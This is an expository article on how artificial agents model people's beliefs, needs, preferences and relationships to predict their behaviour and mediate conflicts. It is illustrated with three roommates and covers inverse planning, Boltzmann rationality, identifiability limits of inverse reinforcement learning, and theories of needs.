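# Artificial agents that model people's needs, goals and relationships to predict behaviour and mediate conflict

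## What it means for an artificial agent to model a person

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as steering a robot or writing a message. An agent models a person when it keeps a description of what that person perceives, remembers, feels, needs and values, and uses it to predict what the person will do. Engineers want such models mainly to assist people without waiting for exact orders and to help people who disagree find terms they can all accept.

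A scenario from *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), written for an experiment on AI mediators, shows what mediating a conflict requires. Three roommates, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. Ana likes to clean the bathroom, needs strict quiet hours and wants guests no more than once a week. Ben prefers to clean the kitchen, cares about quiet only during exam periods and is happy to have guests several days a week. Chloe has not yet said what she wants.

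Splitting every difference, with guests on two or three nights and quiet on alternate evenings, would please nobody much. Ben hardly needs the noisy evenings, and half a week of quiet is little use to Ana. A better deal probably exists, since Ben can easily give up noise and Ana might then accept more visitors if they leave early. To find it, a helper has to know how much each demand matters to the person who makes it, and why. It also has to know what the three believe about one another. If Ana gets up at five for work and has never told Ben, for example, Ben will take the request for silence as fussiness, and explaining the reason may help more than any bargain.

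### Beliefs, needs, goals and bonds

Modelling a person draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict action. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term, choosing the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. Some writers prefer "mindreading" or "folk psychology", and *At the heart of human communication* explains the slight differences in emphasis. An agent can attribute a belief to someone without sharing it. For example, it can record that Ana thinks Ben plays music to annoy her, and predict that she will dismiss an apology, while also recording that she is wrong about his motive.

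A need is something a person must continue to have, such as food, safety or belonging, and lacking it drives them to act. A goal is something a person is currently trying to bring about. Ana's need for sleep could give her the goal of having silence after ten, swapping bedrooms with Chloe, or getting Ben to wear headphones. In *From needs to goals and representations* (2017), the psychologist Carol Dweck builds a theory of personality in which people pursue goals that would meet their basic needs and, as they do so, develop beliefs, emotional associations and tendencies to act. The difference between needs and goals matters a great deal to a mediator, because Ana's need for sleep may be compatible with Ben's evenings even though her goal of silence is not.

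A preference is a ranking of one option over another, stated or shown by choice, and it does not specify the reason for the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, Ana may prefer one guest night to four because she cares about privacy, or because she thinks it unfair that visitors use hot water she helps to pay for. Ben can win her over by paying more of the bill if her concern is fairness, but not if it is privacy.

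Privacy and fairness are values, lasting standards by which a person judges goals and actions. Schwartz (2022) stresses that values apply across actions and situations, so someone who insists on an even cleaning rota will probably insist on an even split of credit at work. Schwartz also describes values as referring to desirable goals, which makes the two slightly harder to distinguish. In practice, they differ in how long they last, since Ana's goal of a quiet Tuesday ends once she achieves it, but she continues to value fairness however often she acts fairly.

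Emotions depend on several of these at once. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a model that first infers what a person believed and wanted. It then checks whether events matched the person's expectations and satisfied their preferences, and uses the results to predict feelings such as relief, guilt or envy. An unannounced guest on Tuesday frustrates Ana's preference. If Ben had promised a quiet night, the visit also breaks her expectation, so a helper should predict a different and probably angrier reaction.

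A social bond is a relationship between people, such as friendship or kinship, that changes how burdensome an action is, what it means and what obligations it creates. Thomas (2024), in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, proposes that people represent a relationship by its kind and its strength. The kinds are communal sharing, where people treat themselves as one unit, authority ranking, where one person ranks above another, and equality matching, where people stay separate and keep things even. Strength covers how much the two expect of each other and how likely they are to stay together. Roommates who met through an advertisement will tend to keep track of whose turn it is to wash up, while siblings sharing a flat might find this insulting. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, make the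 same point about ethics, arguing that conduct that counts as cooperative between friends may not count as cooperative between housemates or strangers. Knowing the bond also helps an agent predict behaviour. *Inferring the internal structure of groups* gives the example that if Susan has authority over Bob, she will give him more orders than he gives her, whereas friends will invite each other. A mediator who learns that Ana holds the lease on the flat she shares with Ben should therefore expect Ben to concede more readily, and should ask whether the concession is acceptable to him.

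### From perception to proposal

In the early 1990s, the social scientist Kathleen Carley and the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what a program would need to stand in for a human in a social simulation. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reprints the list. It includes perception, movement, memory for places, people and tasks, the skills of asking, answering and giving commands, and finally models of other agents and of the organisation they belong to. Carley and Newell had managed everything except these two kinds of model, which a mediator depends on.

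An agent for the shared flat would first gather evidence by reading messages, listening to complaints and perhaps noting who washed up. Most of this evidence is partial, and some of it is self-serving. The agent must then remember each statement, such as "quiet after ten", along with who said it and when. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from researchers on multi-agent systems, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) ask that a model of a person distinguish whose belief it represents, what supports the inference and whether it is still current. For example, a complaint that Ana made in exam week may no longer apply by July.

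The agent infers mental states from the stored evidence. *MindPower* (2025) expresses this stage as explicit statements for a robot that assists people. The robot notes where a person believes an object is, where it really is, and that the two conflict. It then forms a desire to help the person find the object, an intention to fetch it, a decision, and a plan made of basic movements. Inferring hidden goals from behaviour is harder than identifying a false belief about an object, because many goals can explain the same act. Mathematical methods exist for weighing the possible goals.

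The agent then predicts how a person will respond to each move it could make. Researchers call the part of the agent that does this a social world model. For example, if the agent suggests that guests leave by ten, Ana might accept, ask for nine or stop talking. Her response depends partly on what she thinks Ben is trying to do, so the agent may need to model Ana's model of Ben.

A proposal draws on models of at least two people. It aims for joint gains, the extra benefit two parties get by trading concessions on issues that matter differently to each. Bergen and Kraus built a system that talks privately to one roommate and has no information about what the others want. They accept that it cannot, on its own, find trades that depend on the other side's preferences. The system prepares the roommate and writes a summary for a human mediator, a neutral third party who helps others reach their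 own agreement and cannot impose one.

Finally, the agent updates its model of the person. If Ana turns the offer down, the agent may have mistaken her goal, her preference may have changed, or she may not want a machine to arrange her evenings. Mirsky and colleagues warn against treating such signals as interchangeable, since each calls for a different correction. An agent that treats every refusal as bargaining will keep improving its offer even when Ana doesn't want it to make the arrangements.

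Most of this modelling at present relies on two technologies, language models and reinforcement learning. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Its training text includes many accounts of people quarrelling and making up, so it can suggest from a few lines why Ana might be angry. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent should favour it) scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers often use reinforcement learning to refine language models. For a mediator, the reward function is difficult to choose,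 because rewarding every signed agreement would favour deals that Ana accepts because she is tired.

### Modelling needs and having them

A program can also represent needs by giving a language model a character to play. *PsychoAgent* (2026) gives the model the character of Sara, a 32-year-old teacher who is attached to her daughter and believes that a stable home is a shared responsibility. Sara also has a bank of memories, each with one number for how much it stands out and another for how good or bad it feels. The electricity bill that her husband forgot to pay gets 0.40 and −0.50, while her daughter's online presentation at ten o'clock, which requires the laptop, gets 0.30 and 0.00. The program then generates what Sara says and does next.

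Sara's needs belong to the agent in the sense that they steer its choices, whether or not the program feels anything. A mediator could keep the same entries about a real Sara, but it would use them to predict her, while its own choices served another aim, such as finding terms that both spouses accept. If one of those entries were wrong, the mediator would be mistaken about a real person, who could object, whereas a wrong entry in the simulated Sara just makes a different character. The robot in *MindPower* has a desire of its own, to solve whatever problem the person has, so the content of that desire comes from its model of the person. A mediator with independent needs, such as being liked or keeping the conversation going, would become another party to the dispute.

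An agent can use its own planner to guess someone else's goals, roughly by working out what it would do in that person's place. Mirsky and colleagues call this goal mirroring. The agent may end up predicting what it would do itself rather than what the person will do. Premack and Woodruff saw the same problem in animals and suggested changing the actor to see whether the prediction changes. The same check works for machines. If a helper forecasts the same reply from two roommates, Ana and Ben, it is modelling roommates in general rather than either person.

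### A short history

Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, four videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They paused each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, compared with about 12 expected from guessing, and all three errors were on one problem, a box weighed down with cement blocks. The same objects appeared in every scene, so she could not have succeeded by matching pictures. But Premack and Woodruff conceded that she might have learned such sequences from her own life, which the experiment could not rule out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a proper test of whether an animal understands another's mind must use a situation new to that animal. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) uses the same requirement to challenge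 a recent claim that bonobos recognise ignorance in people.

Wimmer and Perner (1983) devised a cleaner test for children, in which a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object move elsewhere. To say where the character will look, the child has to separate the character's false belief from what the child knows. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, children come to understand other people's desires at about 18 months but false beliefs only at four or five. Subtler measures, such as eye movements, have not settled how early the ability starts. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a study across many laboratories, found that the eye movements of 703 adults distinguished an informed actor from an ignorant one, but those of 521 toddlers did not. Call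 and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand goals and knowledge, but none that they understand false beliefs. Eight years later, great apes passed a false-belief test that tracked where they looked, a result Bugnyar (2017) reviews in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*.

By the 1960s, political scientists had a simulation called Crisiscom for studying international conflicts, as Holme and Tsvetkova recount. From the late 1980s, programmers built belief-desire-intention agents, which store what they take to be true, what they would like, and what they have committed to doing. Some of these agents also stored beliefs about other agents' beliefs. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) gives a formal version in which beliefs motivate desires and support intentions, and intentions fulfil desires. People could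 inspect the agents' reasoning, but engineers had to write most of the knowledge in by hand, and nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter in, say, a shared flat.

Later systems learned more of the model from evidence. Inverse planning, which psychologists put into mathematical form in 2009, works back from an action to the beliefs, goals and costs that would have made it worth taking. By 2016 other researchers had described a machine that serves a person's goal without being given that goal at the outset. Language models then removed much of the need to write the model by hand, because they can propose an interpretation of almost any situation that someone can describe. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. They want to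 combine the two approaches, using the language model to suggest interpretations and an explicit record, like those in older systems, to hold the evidence, the uncertainty and the history. Dennett's worry has also returned, because the training data of a system trained on much of the written record already includes many false-belief stories.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal theory can show under which assumptions an observer can infer a person's goals from behaviour, but not whether real people meet those assumptions. Psychology experiments measure how well human observers infer goals, which provides a standard for machines.

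Whether these models predict how people respond is a separate question. Tests of language models present written cases and compare the system's answers with an answer key. Simulations of artificial roommates in a virtual flat show what behaviour a given mechanism of needs, emotion and memory would produce, but they are only as realistic as their designers' assumptions. A stronger test compares predictions with what specific, real people later said or did.

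To learn whether modelling people helps settle disputes, researchers have to let people use an artificial assistant or mediator and compare the results with those from a human mediator or no help at all. Researchers can also observe how people use these tools in their own disputes, including in ways an ethics board would not have approved for an experiment, but this seldom shows how the dispute would have gone without the tool.

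## Theory: inferring goals from behaviour

To work back from an action to a goal, an observer needs a rule for how goals lead to actions. The simplest rule is that people always do what serves their goal best, but then a single slip, such as turning into the wrong street, would rule out the true goal for good. Most formal work instead uses Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability growing exponentially in the option's utility. Utility is a number for how good an option is for the person after subtracting its costs, and it can include a term for how much the person cares about a friend or roommate. The probability of choosing option a is

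P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

where U is utility and the sum runs over every available option b. In other words, P(a) is proportional to exp(β × U(a)). Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. When β is zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect rationality.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the possible goals:

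P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(action | other goal) × P(other goal),

where the sum covers every goal under consideration, including the one on the left. In practice, the observer starts with a probability for each goal, multiplies it by how likely the action would be if the person had that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is inverse planning written as a formula.

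### A worked example

Suppose that Chloe, the roommate who has not said what she wants, walks past a near café to reach a far one. The walk to the near café costs her 1 unit of effort and the walk to the far one costs 3. The observer considers two goals. If Chloe prefers the far café, its coffee is worth 5 to her and the near café's is worth 2. If she prefers the near café, the values are reversed. With β set to 1, the choice rule gives these probabilities:

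| Goal | Utility of far café | Utility of near café | Probability of going far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers far | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Prefers near | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.007 |

If the observer starts with even odds, belief in "prefers far" rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.007), or about 0.99, after one walk.

If Chloe had stopped at the near café, belief in "prefers near" would have risen only to about 0.79, because someone who prefers the far café might still stop at the near one to save effort. Actions that take effort are therefore more informative than convenient ones. The result also depends on β. If β is 0.1, meaning she chooses almost at random, the walk to the far café raises belief in "prefers far" only to 0.58. An observer rarely knows β and has to assume a value or estimate it from other choices.

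### Sequences of actions

Most behaviour consists of many small steps, some of which make sense only in light of later ones. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, extends the inference to sequences. Researchers describe the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows all of this and has to infer the reward function.

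For each candidate reward function, the observer computes Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. Q replaces U in the choice rule, so the probability of each step is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). The observer multiplies these probabilities across the sequence, and then by the prior, to get the new belief in that reward function. This takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate.

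*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that economists reached almost the same mathematics separately. In their version, people never make mistakes and always pick the best option, but what is best depends partly on passing influences the observer cannot see, such as a craving or a sore foot. If these influences follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, choices come out in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. Mistakes and hidden influences therefore explain the data equally well, but they have different implications for a helper. Chloe would welcome a correction if her odd choice was a slip, but not if she had a private reason for it.

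The largest published application of the method that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Comparisons between two options

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by showing them two answers and asking which is better. With only two options and β equal to 1, the Boltzmann rule simplifies to

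P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))),

where rA and rB are the rewards of the two options. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A is better than B by 1, the person picks A 73 per cent of the time, as with the cafés, and a gap of 3 raises this to 95 per cent. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers fit a preference model (a model trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two options a person would choose) and then use its scores as the reward for training the language model.

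*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only differences matter, adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and a score has no meaning by itself. If a mediator had one such model for Ana and another for Ben, it could not conclude that Ana cares more because her score is 7 and his is 5.

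Real comparisons also violate the model's assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ana might do this with three house rules if she decides one comparison by quiet, another by cost and the last by fairness. No set of three numbers, one for each rule, can reproduce her answers. Pooling answers from different people causes another problem. Suppose half of a group rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, or if the two halves ranked them A, C, B and B, C, A. Developers cannot distinguish these groups using pairwise comparisons, however many they collect, but they can using full rankings of the three options.

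*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the reward a person would act on after deliberating from the odds of their choices when they attend to only part of what is in front of them. A Bradley–Terry model fits those odds, so it can predict hasty answers well but still misrepresent what the person would want on reflection.

### Rational people and perverse ones

In the café example, β was positive, which means that Chloe tends to choose what is good for her. She would behave the same way if β were −1 and all her utilities had the opposite sign, so that the far café was worth −2 and the near one −1. She would then dislike both cafés, dislike the far one more, and tend to choose the worse option. The choice rule multiplies β by U, so the two minus signs cancel and she still goes to the far café with probability 0.73. The same holds for every choice she could make, so an observer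 who starts with even odds between the two accounts will still have even odds after watching a thousand walks. Standard models avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, but no observation of people's choices could confirm that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They add that a machine acting under this much uncertainty has no safe course, because whatever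 it does, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's other main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any correct pair has to be enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Three absurd accounts come close to this minimum:

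- The person wants nothing and simply behaves as observed.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails perfectly.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible account gives another account that is almost as short, because reversing a sign takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, and give arguments but no proof. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong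 and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. But to invent a language that favours the right account, someone would already need to know which account is right.

Their poker example shows the same problem in an ordinary situation. Alice holds a strong hand against Bob, who has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. These goals are opposites, but each leads her to call when paired with a different belief. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, but only after working out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

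### Ambiguity when the model of the person is right

Even if an observer knows that Ben follows the Boltzmann rule and knows his β, many reward functions will fit what he does. Researchers call this collection the feasible set (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, 2025). Say Ben takes a bus that runs late half the time. He might value an on-time arrival at 4 and a late one at 0, or, if he enjoys reading on the bus, the other way round. Either way, the ride is worth 2 on average, so he takes it equally often. If the company then makes the bus punctual nine times out of ten, the ride is worth 3.6 under the first account and 0.4 under the second.

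*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) determines exactly which reward functions fit the observed behaviour under each of the three most common models of behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, as long as the surroundings stay the same, all the reward functions that fit rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless. If the surroundings change even slightly, this is no longer guaranteed. The reward functions that fit then always include some at distance 1 from each other in the new surroundings, on Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1.

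Watching someone in more than one environment can reduce this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. In Ben's case, the observer could wait for the timetable to improve. A second environment does not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a perverse Ben would also behave the same way as a rational one under the new timetable.

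### Errors in the model of the person

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate find that this depends on which part of the model is wrong. An observer who uses the wrong β under the Boltzmann model still ranks the person's options correctly, because this error only scales the inferred rewards up or down. But if the observer is slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the inferred goal can be very wrong.

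The reason is that an observer can add a bonus for arriving in a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it without changing the predicted behaviour. The two cancel only if the discount factor, γ, is right. With a bonus of 10,000, an error of 0.01 in γ leaves 100 points uncancelled, which would outweigh any preference between cafés. Bonuses this large may seem unlikely, and these theorems concern what is possible rather than what is typical, but Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when they restrict which reward functions are allowed.

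People also discount future rewards differently from the standard models. Those models use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Psychologists find that people's choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), so its value falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. With k equal to 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the outset, since its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so they go home.

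People with the same wishes can behave in three different ways when offered a gym membership. A resolute person buys it and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it and never goes, and a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the naive person values paying for the membership itself.

Skalse and Abate prove that even when an observer knows how a person discounts future rewards, the person's behaviour leaves their reward function too ambiguous to determine what they would do if they discounted differently. The proof covers tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. This ambiguity limits what a helper can do for someone who is often tempted. If Ana keeps agreeing on Sunday to clean on Saturday and then stays in bed, the helper may not be able to work out from her behaviour what a more patient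 Ana would choose.

### Can better assumptions or more evidence help?

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, which seems to contradict the claim that it cannot be done. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and propose adding a few of them to machines. For instance, almost everyone would assume that Chloe isn't trying to make herself miserable, and that assumption is enough to rule out her perverse double.

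A well-chosen assumption can make it possible to infer beliefs or goals from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, which let the researchers infer what each player believed about where to aim a serve. Economists often assume the value of one action in every situation, such as zero for staying at home, and derive all the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If Chloe loves staying at home, the model will still fit her past behaviour perfectly, but its account of what she wants will be wrong, and its predictions may be wrong too when something changes.

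It is harder to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A mediator that used Ana's idea of a reasonable person would tend to interpret Ben's choices as mistakes.

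Another option, which Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest, is to gather several kinds of evidence, such as choices, rankings and plain statements. The machine can also ask questions in an assistance game, a formal setting in which the person and the machine are both scored by a goal that only the person knows. Asking Ben whether he minds a late bus would take seconds and settle a question that months of watching him travel might not. But speech is also behaviour, so the impossibility result covers it too. A perverse Chloe who always walks to the café she likes least might also always name it as her favourite, and reversing one sign produces both habits. The assumption that people mostly mean what they say rules her out. That assumption is reasonable in casual conversation, but less so in a negotiation, where both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

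Chan and colleagues found that some irrational people's goals are easier to infer than those of rational people. They simulated people with eight types of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, in small artificial worlds with 64 possible reward functions. They measured how well an observer who knew the type and strength of the irrationality could infer the true reward function. Every type except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

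If Chloe goes to the far café on 73 mornings out of 100, the observer can infer that she values it about 1 unit more. A perfectly rational Chloe would go on all 100 mornings whether the difference was 1 or 10, so the observer couldn't tell which. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues found that drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever they wanted, so the observer did little better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook when they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

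The advantage depends on modelling the irrationality correctly. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its starting guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never considered the larger one further on, and the observer wrongly infers that the two are worth about the same to them. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often good enough, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that tiny errors in the discount factor can be disastrous. The results probably differ because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, while Chan and colleagues gave the observer a short list of modest ones, which left little room for huge bonuses that cancel out.

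This is encouraging for engineers who can write a sensible list of candidates, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Chan and colleagues told the observer which bias each simulated person had. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Real people also mix several biases and change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling uncertain or biased people assumes that their behaviour is fixed. Chloe, for example, may walk past the near café because she hasn't tried it yet.

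### What the theorems leave open about prediction

This problem does not rule out predicting what people will do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts the person perfectly, and ask what else it can learn. The rational Chloe and the perverse one go to the far café equally often, so a machine can predict her visits without deciding which one she is. It has to decide when it acts for her, because one account implies that it should order her the far café's coffee and the other that it should steer her away from it. Whether the machine should serve her preferences at all is a separate question.

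A machine can also predict behaviour without inferring goals, by learning what people did in similar situations. This works well when there are enough similar situations to learn from, but otherwise a model of what people want may be the only basis for a forecast. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. Economists used the cars that Danish drivers bought and traded under this tax to infer what the drivers value, then simulated other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Ambiguity about rewards can make this kind of forecast wrong, and Denmark would have to change the tax to test it.

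Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. An agent could therefore forecast behaviour under many of these reward functions and rely only on the predictions they share. This would suit a mediator, because a new proposal puts people in a situation they have not faced before. If Ben would accept a guest curfew under every plausible account of his goals, the mediator can suggest it without knowing which account is true.

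The problem changes again with several people, because each person's best move depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) addresses such cases by looking for a reward that leads to nearly the same responses as the true one, rather than recovering the true reward exactly. For the flat, this would mean predicting how Ben will react to each thing Ana might do, even if the estimate of what he wants is wrong. But the paper shows that even this can be impossible when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies. If Ana has always complained and Ben has always ignored her, their history may not reveal what he would do if she offered him something.

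## Theory: preferences, needs, values and norms

Inverse planning and preference models are both based on the assumption that an agent should learn people's preferences. Critics think it should instead learn people's needs, their values or the norms they live by. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about how to behave, such as keeping promises or not phoning people at midnight.

These proposals disagree most about people who keep choosing things they say they regret. Suppose Ben watches short videos in bed until 2 a.m. most nights and says most mornings that he wishes he had stopped at midnight. The sound wakes Ana, who suggests switching off the flat's internet at midnight. A mediator would want to know whether Ben will agree to the plan, whether he will stick to it, and whether it would be good for him.

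### Preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "preferentist" for the views they think dominate work on making AI serve people. On these views, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, and rational agents maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These views also imply that a machine should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or some combination of preferences if it serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all of these claims, but there is a good case for them.

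Preferences are easier to observe than values because they show up in behaviour. Anyone can see which café Chloe walks to, but even Chloe may be unsure what her values are. Serving preferences also lets a machine stay neutral between ways of life. It can serve a monk and a gambler without deciding which of them lives better or requiring either to justify himself.

Preferences also allow a person to compare very different things on one scale. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions are:

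- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** their preferences change smoothly as the probabilities change.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options doesn't change which they prefer.

This also gives a way to measure utility. The house rule Ana likes best is assigned a utility of 1, and the one she likes least is assigned 0. If she is indifferent between a third rule and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third rule has a utility of 0.7. A mediator could use this method to put quiet, rent and guests on one scale for her.

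Defenders add that other people can exploit anyone who breaks the conditions. In a "money pump", someone whose preferences go round in a cycle pays a little for each swap and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. This argument is less convincing for completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither better without being indifferent, because adding a small sum of money to one option wouldn't settle the matter. A trader could try to get them to swap democracy plus the small sum for security, and then security for democracy without the sum. But they can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, a reply that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Thornley. If this is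 right, a rational person can have gaps in their preferences, and a machine that fills those gaps with numbers will push the person towards something they haven't decided they want.

On hundreds of nights Ben has chosen videos over sleep, and on nearly as many mornings he has said he would rather have slept. Ana's proposal therefore seems harmful to him if we go by his choices but helpful if we go by what he says. A preferentist can record both as preferences but needs a reason to favour one.

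### Needs

One possible reason is that Ben needs sleep. The best-known theory of needs is the hierarchy that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. *Fairness, Trust, and Well-Being Among Young Adults* summarises it with physiological needs such as food and sleep at the bottom, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. Lower needs dominate until a person has largely met them. Simply Psychology's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* quotes Maslow as saying that "man lives by bread alone — when there is no bread". If the order were strict, a mediator could use it to rank Ana's sleep well above Chloe's wish for company.

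The evidence that Maslow's needs matter to happiness is stronger than the evidence that they follow a fixed order. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the theory with Gallup surveys from 155 countries between 2005 and 2010. According to the University of Illinois, they found that meeting the needs was important to happiness everywhere, but that the order in which people met them had little bearing on how much each contributed. Diener told the university's news bureau that people could report good relationships and self-actualisation even when their basic needs and safety were not fully secure. In *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023) used data on 69,000 people in 48 nations and found that finances, health, family, friends, work and leisure all predicted individuals' life satisfaction. They count this as support for Maslow, but the same correlations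 could appear if needs had no fixed order.

In *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs*, participants rated belonging as the most important need, physiological needs second and self-actualisation last. They also rated their physiological needs as the least satisfied of the five, so under a strict hierarchy those needs should have been the most important to them. Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023) attributes the theory's popularity mainly to the appeal of the pyramid that textbooks use to present it.

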